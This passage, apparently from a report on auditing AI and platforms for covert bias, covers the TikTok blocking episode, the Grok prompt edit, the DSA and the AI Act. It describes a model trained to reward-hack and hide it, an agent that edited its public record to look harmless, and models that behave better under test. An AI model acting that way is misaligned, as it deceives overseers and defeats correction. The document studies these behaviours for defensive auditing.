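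By the next day, users were reporting that they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in direct messages. Jeffrey Epstein was a convicted sex offender and a former friend of Trump. According to NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), they saw a notice that the message might violate TikTok's guidelines and that TikTok hadn't sent it, "to protect our community". Other users complained that their videos about immigration raids, or about federal agents killing Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, were getting no views.

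This looked very suspicious because the new owners had a possible motive, the timing fitted, and the notice described a breach of the rules instead of a technical error. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring criticism of Trump. His office said it had "independently confirmed" instances of suppression. According to Black Enterprise's *California To Investigate TikTok Over Reports of Censorship On Anti-Trump Content* (2026), the office had tried sending a message containing "Epstein" and received the warning. This confirmed that the warning appeared, but it wasn't independent evidence of censorship, because the office had tested the same word in the same app during the same outage.

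In NPR's tests, some users could send the name and others couldn't. The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts* reports that The Verge also tried other words, and found that TikTok blocked many harmless single-word messages, such as "test", but let through sentences containing the same words. A ban on the name wouldn't explain either result.

TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was investigating. The Los Angeles Times' *As Newsom slams suppression of anti-Trump content, TikTok blames a technical glitch* (2026) reports that the company blamed the wider problems on a power cut at a data centre, which it said had caused "a cascading systems failure" and made some videos appear to have no views. Oracle confirmed on January 27 that one of its data centres had lost power because of the weather. An outage could plausibly break a message filter,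 but TikTok's explanation doesn't show how the outage produced a notice about guidelines. NPR reported that day that the exact cause of the blocked messages was still under review, and TikTok doesn't appear to have published a cause since.

In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics compared public videos containing political keywords, including "ice", "trump" and "epstein", with videos containing the non-political "recipe" and "oscar". New posts containing any of these words fell almost to zero on January 25, and total views of both kinds of video fell sharply and then began to recover. This is good evidence against widespread suppression of the political topics. But the academics couldn't see private messages or rule out suppression of a small number of posts.

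A keyword count could also miss a change that hid posts critical of Trump while promoting favourable ones. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) compared opposing sides of three political issues directly. It found no evidence of moderate-to-large suppression of either side, and oppositional videos got more reactions per view. Its power analysis shows how large an effect it could have detected, and a smaller one remains possible. The study covered only the reach of videos, so it doesn't explain the blocked messages.

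Newsom asked California's justice department to examine the matter, but the department told the Los Angeles Times that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Neither the department nor the governor's office appears to have published any findings.

### A test that could have separated a fault from a policy

The Verge was right to compare "Epstein" with "test", and a larger version of that comparison could have distinguished three explanations: a ban on the name, a fault that affects short messages, and a spam filter that reacts when thousands of people suddenly send the same word. Nobody has shown that such a filter was responsible, but people were probably sending both words unusually often that day, so the experiment needs a word that few people were sending, such as "Einstein".

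| Explanation | "Epstein" | "Test" | "Einstein" | A sentence naming Epstein | "Epstein" after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the name | Blocked | Sent | Sent | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fault affecting short messages | Often blocked | Often blocked | Often blocked | Sent | Sent |
| Spam filter reacting to a burst | Blocked | Blocked | Sent | Sent | Sent once the burst ends |

Because the blocking varied between users, each account should send every message, in random order. If many more accounts can send "Einstein" but not "Epstein" than the reverse, the app is probably treating the names differently, as with the matched complaints about landlords and buses.

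The auditor should run the test both during the outage and after the repairs. A test run only afterwards couldn't distinguish a repaired fault from a ban that the company quietly withdrew once people had noticed it. Comparing American with British users wouldn't settle the question. A post on X claimed that messages containing the name still went through in the UK, but the change of owner and the outage both affected the US service, so either could explain the difference.

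TikTok could have answered the question much faster. If its records show which rule blocked each message, it could check whether the name was on a list or the filter had failed.

Good Authority points out that false accusations do a harm beyond embarrassment, which it calls the "Suspect's Dividend": a company that expects people to accuse it of bias whatever it does has less reason to avoid bias.

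### The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the behaviour lasted several hours.

xAI investigated and said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't disclose who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes.

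This explanation is more convincing than TikTok's because it identifies a component, a time and a mechanism that could produce exactly this behaviour. Outsiders can partly check it, since Grok's replies on X are public. If the strange replies had started the day before the edit, the edit couldn't be the whole cause. But the explanation comes from xAI, and nobody outside the company has confirmed who made the change or why.

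When users asked for an explanation, Grok's replies also attributed its behavior to a prompt that instructed it to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect this even in unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns against relying on such explanations, because language models often make things up. A model may also repeat a theory from users' questions.

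The edit was easy to spot because it affected unrelated conversations. If it had changed only answers to questions about South Africa, many users might have taken them for the model's ordinary opinion, and the change could have lasted much longer.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A second incident within three months doesn't show that the company wanted either change, but it does suggest that its earlier controls were inadequate.

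### What internal records and insiders can add

**Published prompts** let outsiders look for a suspicious instruction and test its effect. After the May incident, xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public can comment on changes. A published prompt won't reveal a bias that comes from training, and it may not match the one in use, so the auditor has to check the results against the live product.

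**Version histories** show what changed between a normal week and an abnormal one. If the operator made 64 changes in that period and can rerun old versions, it can test the version halfway through, then keep halving the range of changes that could be responsible. Six tests will find the responsible change, provided there is only one and the bias is large enough to show clearly in each test.

**Logs** can show what entered and left each component and who changed its settings. The AI under investigation shouldn't be able to edit them, since the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test changed its earlier public activity to look harmless. Logs also contain only what a company chose to record, so a lack of incriminating records is weak evidence of innocence. Court documents described in NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) show that TikTok avoided surveying its users' ages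 because it worried about having to give the results to a US regulator.

**Source code** provides limited evidence of manipulation. Duffy's *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future* (2026) reports that US senator Ed Markey doubts whether reviewing the code can reveal manipulation, for instance if someone hides malicious code in an urgent security update. Even code that hasn't been tampered with shows mainly how a system learns, and what a ranking model promotes also depends on its training data. Identifying who could have changed a component can also be complicated. According to the same article, TikTok's US joint venture planned to retrain the app's algorithm and moderate content for US users, but it licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

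**Insiders** can show what people at a company knew. In the same court case, a former TikTok safety manager, Reagen Maher, testified that she had spent months trying to get executives to act on sexual content involving minors. Opposing lawyers can dispute her interpretation, but a chat log from the time recorded her complaint that colleagues "didn't think the harms are severe enough". TikTok says the citations in NPR's story are cherry-picked. Although the case concerns child safety rather than manipulation, similar messages could show whether managers knew of a bias and left it in place.

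Without such access, outsiders can test for little beyond large changes. TikTok said it hadn't changed its algorithm since the sale, but Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the Good Authority academics, said "we can't verify it" in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). He thought that researchers could notice if TikTok stopped showing political content altogether, but that subtle changes were nearly impossible to detect with the available data.

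### Audits of models with hidden objectives

If the prompt and settings look harmless, the cause may be in the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could find an aim that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Researchers taught a language model about flaws that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, supposedly have. One supposed flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws, and it then exploited others that it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

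Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain some of this. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, which were a large clue for any team that could search the data. An operator trying to hide something probably wouldn't hand over such documents.

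Later work has tried to automate these investigations. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. A single investigation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. At the 13% rate, even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, that result would lower a 2% probability of a hidden objective only to about 1.7%.

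*AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and studied the answers, but users of a summary feature often can't question its model directly. Tools for examining a model's internals, which require access to its weights, sometimes helped, but a tool that worked well by itself didn't necessarily make the investigator more successful. How easy a behaviour was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model.

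In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find. An auditor responding to a real alarm doesn't know whether there is, and may keep searching until some harmless quirk looks like a secret aim.

### Evidence of intent

An auditor who finds a bias in an AI system can't easily tell from the system's outputs alone whether the operator chose the bias, training produced it by accident, or the model is pursuing an aim of its own.

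| Evidence | Operator's choice | Training by-product | Model's own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias after removing the operator's instructions | Usually disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Company records | Someone requested the direction | Skewed data or ratings, but no request | No request for the aim |
| Behaviour when the same habit no longer serves the suspected aim | Depends on the instruction | Habit continues | Behaviour changes to serve the aim |

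**An operator's choice** is easiest to establish when an instruction names the topic and the desired answer, as xAI says the edit to Grok's prompt did. Even then, the choice may have been one employee's rather than the company's. The guideline behind the bias in Grok's explanations of abortion posts is much weaker evidence, because it never mentioned abortion. To show that X wanted that result, an auditor would need more evidence, such as internal tests that revealed it before launch. If an operator learns of a bias and keeps the feature unchanged for months without a good reason, the bias is no longer just an accident.

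An operator can also train a preference into the model, in which case removing the prompt wouldn't remove the bias. The auditor would have to look at the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers, and at why the company included or excluded particular training data.

**A training by-product** is a more likely explanation if models from several companies share the bias. The editing models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tended to push posts in similar directions, and similar training explains this more easily than separate decisions to favour the same causes. Retraining a copy of the model with balanced data or ratings is a more direct test. If the bias disappears, the original data probably caused it, although someone may have skewed that data on purpose.

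Attributing manipulation to **a model's own aim** requires evidence that the model adapts its behaviour to reach an outcome. Suppose a summariser softens tenants' complaints about their landlord. An auditor can give it chats in which landlords complain about the city, where softening would hurt the landlords. If it softens those too, it probably softens complaints in general. If it strengthens the landlords' complaints, and finds another way to help landlords when the auditor blocks that one, an aim becomes more plausible. A further sign would be that it stops favouring landlords when it appears to detect a test.

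Even this wouldn't show that the aim was the model's own, because a company or a saboteur could have trained the model to pursue it. To rule that out, the auditor would need to check the training history for any instructions, data or rewards designed to produce the aim. Proving that there were none is very difficult, so an auditor will often have to report which component caused the bias and leave the question of intent open.

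## Keeping the monitoring independent and giving it access

The company that runs a channel usually holds the records that would show where a bias came from. It also has the strongest reason to report that nothing is wrong, so someone else has to be able to check.

### Who could do the monitoring

| Monitor | What it can see | What may bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Messages its servers can read, rankings, settings and holdout results | Finding manipulation could cost it users and lead to fines |
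| AI developer | Training data, model versions and requests to its servers, but often not what recipients saw | It wants to keep the platform as a customer |
| Regulator | Internal documents it has the power to demand | Political pressure, and reliance on companies' cooperation |
| Academics | Public posts, test accounts, donated records and experiments | They need continued access, and striking results are easier to publish |
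| Journalists | Leaks, insiders and quick tests of the live product | "No manipulation found" makes a poor story |
| Users | Their own screens, including private chats | They may already have taken a side |

Regulators have the most power to demand evidence, but they don't always share it. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, describes asking the European Commission why it hadn't published its decision to fine X. The Commission replied that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". The decision became public only because the US House of Representatives released it. The text showed that the Commission had relied partly on evidence from civil society groups, so even a regulator with legal powers benefits from outsiders' tests.

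A sensible arrangement assigns each test to whoever can run it and has someone with a different interest check the result. For example, only the company that runs the tenants' messaging app can keep randomly chosen users off a feature, but a university could draw the list of those users and receive the raw results at the same time as the company.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms. It places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

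**Article 34** requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, civic discourse, elections and health.

**Article 37** requires a yearly independent audit, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data for studying systemic risks, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform and has applied since 2023. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, for which researchers apply through a national regulator. This second route opened on October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

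Non-public data could fill some of the largest gaps in outside audits. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists personal recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. A Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données* gave another example, the results of companies' own algorithm tests. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their internal data, because researchers can't request data they don't know exists.

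The tenants' app would get none of this scrutiny. It is far too small, and the DSA's platform rules generally don't cover private messaging.

Even for the largest platforms, the first two articles depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, write that auditors have mostly checked procedures, and that X received the only critical report in the first round of audits and then switched auditors.

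Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many auditors in 2026 also declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the shopping site Shein, some of them about how the company explains its recommender system and lets users change it. The auditors said regulators had confidential evidence they couldn't see. An audit may therefore offer no opinion on the areas where suspicion is greatest. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Some auditors have been tougher. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

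### How researcher access has worked

Researchers lost two important sources of public data before the route to non-public data opened. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of this to X's failures on researcher access. X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and banned them from collecting it independently. The rest was for X's advertising archive and its blue checkmarks. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified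 status, so a checkmark was poor evidence that an account was genuine.

X then promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape (automatically collect) public data from the site. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from July 2026 to make the changes, followed by an external audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, particularly its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

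There are good reasons to wait for results. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of researchers' applications. Researchers choose whether to report to the tracker, so it may overrepresent failures, but it showed no applicant who had received direct access from X. X's promise on scraping also doesn't stop it from blocking researchers by technical means.

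Other cases are unfinished. The European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications for access to non-public data, some concerning AI features, and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By December 2026, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA and fined three companies (inSüdthüringen, *Soziale Medien*).

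### What researchers get once they have access

The data that platforms officially provide can leave out the evidence an auditor most needs. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri's research team used sock-puppet accounts to record every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to a device. The team then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces.

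Instagram's interface excluded 49% of the posts because it covers only accounts with enough followers. This rule can create an apparent bias, because if one side of a debate has a few large accounts and the other has many small ones, the second side will look quieter than it was. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often for breaking the site's rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts.

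The interfaces also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's supplied 32 of the 186 fields that its website sends to a browser. The fields missing on the two platforms were mostly about how the company had treated the post, such as whether it had been flagged for lower ranking or labelled as AI-generated. A researcher with full official access could therefore still be unable to tell whether the platform had demoted a post.

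The team could find the gaps only by comparing the official data with its own, which is a strong argument for letting researchers collect data independently. Bekavac and Palmieri want X's external audit to include the same comparison.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Four parts are relevant here:

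| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | A ban on certain manipulative AI systems | February 2, 2025 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation of general-purpose models, and risk assessment for the most powerful ones | August 2, 2025 |
| Article 50 | Disclosure of AI interaction and AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Annex III | Safeguards for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence votes | December 2, 2027 |

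The last date was originally August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed it.

**The ban in Article 5** covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This reference's definition of covert manipulation doesn't require harm, so the ban would leave much of it legal. For example, an app that softened a tenant's complaint about a noisy lift would be very hard to prosecute under this article.

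The disclosure rules in Article 50 are more useful against disguised AI accounts, because providers must design AI systems so that people talking to them know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but this duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote. Organisations that publish AI text to inform the public must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. None of these rules requires anyone to tell users which side a writing tool's edits favour.

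### Whether subtle editing bias falls outside both laws

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a tool can bias people's posts without breaking either law. They make four points about the AI Act:

- Developers must document how they tested a general-purpose model, but it is unclear whether they have to test for biased edits or disclose them.
- Developers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks, but biased edits probably don't count as one.
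- The rules on influencing votes apply only to systems intended for that purpose, which a tool for polishing posts isn't.
- The duty to disclose AI text rarely applies to platforms.

They also think the DSA falls short, because it is unclear whether a court would treat biased edits as a systemic risk. Such edits might harm freedom of expression or civic discourse, but nobody has shown that they do, and the edits needn't be illegal or false.

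The DSA can reasonably be read the other way, because the harms in Article 34 don't all depend on illegal or false content. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how its recommender might draw users into a stream of harmful videos (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The concern was the effect of repeated exposure. The Commission is also still investigating the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

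Vergnolle's legal analysis also supports this reading. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessments. If she is right, X can't exclude "Explain this post" just because an AI model writes the explanations. Researchers also may not have to prove the harm before asking for data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission rejected X's narrow interpretation of systemic risk. Researchers could therefore try to use Article 40 to get the evidence that Tsirtsis and colleagues consider missing.

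But the TikTok finding is preliminary and concerns mental health, and Vergnolle was writing about sexual images. Neither establishes that a small political bias in edited posts is a systemic risk. Even if it is, the DSA would require a large platform to assess and reduce the risk, which is weaker than a ban. The gap therefore looks real for the AI Act but uncertain for the DSA. The Oxford Internet Institute says the two laws "do not directly address" these subtle influences, which is more cautious and easier to defend than the paper's description of existing rules as "powerless".

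The Commission is evaluating the DSA and is taking evidence from the public until January 22, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

### How monitoring can be compromised

**A shared AI supplier** can give the monitor the same blind spot as the system it is checking. If one company's model both rewrites tenants' messages and judges the results, it may treat "concerned" as a fair paraphrase of "angry" in both roles. An update could also change the rewriting tool and the judge at once, so the auditor couldn't compare scores from before and after.

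Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model from OpenAI to judge Grok so that Grok wouldn't judge itself. Using a different supplier only partly solves the problem, because their audit found similar editing biases in models from several companies. The auditor still needs human labels to check the judge. Running a fixed copy of an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers also helps, because no supplier can update it or see what the auditor is testing.

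An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use, so the auditor should compare the test results with records donated by real users. Records from before the project was announced are especially valuable, because nobody could have known then which conversations an auditor would examine.

An auditor who depends on the monitored channel may get unreliable evidence. If all the data comes from the operator, the auditor should check it against screenshots, court documents or independently collected posts. The channel's AI may also distort any warning sent through the channel.

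The monitors should agree on a second channel in advance, such as a phone list or printed notices in stairwells. They can also send a numbered report through it every Friday, even when there is nothing to report, so that recipients know to call if one fails to arrive. If the monitors sent only warnings, the channel could fail without anyone noticing.

Funding can also compromise a monitor's independence. If the app company pays for the monitoring, it should commit the money for several years and give up the right to end the contract over critical findings.

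### The privacy cost

Collecting tenants' private messages to detect manipulation could do more damage than the manipulation itself. A landlord who obtained the messages would know who was planning a rent strike. Tenants might also stop complaining in the chat if they knew someone was recording it.

An auditor can run many tests without private messages. Tracers contain text the auditor wrote, and a paired audit can use published arguments. The auditor should collect real messages only to measure what these tests can't, such as how often summaries leave out complaints in ordinary chats.

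The privacy objection is weaker for public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it could hardly claim the data was too sensitive for vetted researchers. However, selling the data doesn't make it harmless, and the argument doesn't extend to private chats.

**Aggregation** means reporting only totals for a group. It protects privacy well in large groups but can expose people in small ones. If a building's weekly count of complaints falls from 12 to 11 when one tenant leaves the study, anyone who sees both totals can guess that the tenant had complained. Setting a minimum group size and adding a little random noise to the totals reduce this risk. But citywide totals can hide manipulation aimed at a few people, such as the strike's organisers.

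**On-device measurement** keeps the messages on the user's phone. A small program checks whether a summary dropped a complaint that week and sends only "yes" or "no". To protect the user further, it can send the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time. If the true share of phones with a dropped complaint is $\pi$, the expected share of "yes" reports is

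$$r = 0.75\pi + 0.25(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = 2r - 0.5$$

If 30% of phones report "yes", the estimated true share is 10%. Someone who sees a single "yes" can't conclude much, because only a quarter of the "yes" reports would be true.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 phones, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 without the noise, and matching the precision without noise would take about nine times as many phones. The noise also protects privacy less if someone can link a phone's reports over time. A phone whose true answer was always "yes" would report "yes" in about 39 weeks of the year, compared with 13 for a phone whose true answer was always "no". The reports therefore shouldn't carry a lasting identifier.

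Users also have to trust the program. The app company could make it report "no" every time, and a government could demand that it search for something else. An independent group should write it, publish the code and let users remove it.

**Consent** is simple for a rewriting tool, because a tenant can donate their own draft and the AI's version of it. It is harder for a summary, which covers other people's messages. If 90% of tenants would agree to take part, the chance that all 50 members of a chat would agree is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost every large chat, and the few that agreed might be unusual. Count-only reports are a reasonable compromise if everyone in the chat knows about them and can have their messages excluded.

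These methods limit later research, because nobody can rescore messages that the auditor never collected. Donors could keep the messages on their own phones and run an improved classifier there.

### A sample schedule for one messaging app

The schedule below is an illustration for the tenants' app. It assumes that a university team leads the monitoring and that the company cooperates.

| When | Test | Who runs it | Who receives the results |
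|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 20 matched pairs of tracer messages a day between volunteers' phones | University | University and tenants' union |
| Continuously | Count-only reports from phones, added to CUSUM charts each week | University | University and tenants' union |
| Continuously | Public log of changes to models, prompts and filters | App company | Everyone |
| Monthly | Paired audit of the live rewriting and summary tools, with 400 fixed texts and 100 new ones | University, using a judge from another supplier | University, union, app company and AI developer |
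| Monthly | Comparison of donated records with the app's own data | University | University, union and app company |
| Monthly | Drill in which an outsider secretly adds a known bias to some test data | Outside researcher | University, then the public |
| After each model update | The fixed texts, run through the old and new versions on the same day | App company, with the university observing | University, app company and AI developer |
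| After each model update | Randomly chosen communities stay on the old version for four weeks | App company, using the university's random list | University and app company at the same time |

Twenty pairs of tracer messages a day comes to about 600 pairs a month. If every complaint about a landlord arrives, the auditor can be 95% confident that the app drops fewer than about 0.5% of such tracers. The monthly drill tests whether the monitors would notice a real bias.

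When a chart crosses its lower threshold, the university repeats the test with fresh data and tells the union by phone. If the second test confirms the result, the team deposits a copy of the evidence with an outside archive before it contacts the app company, in case the bias disappears once the company knows. The company then has 14 days to respond and can correct mistakes, but it can't block publication. If the bias is endangering people, for example by hiding warnings about a gas leak, the team tells tenants immediately through the second channel. The team also reports confirmed alarms to the relevant regulator, which may be able to demand the records that the university can't see. Every three months, the team publishes its negative results, including the smallest bias each test could have detected.
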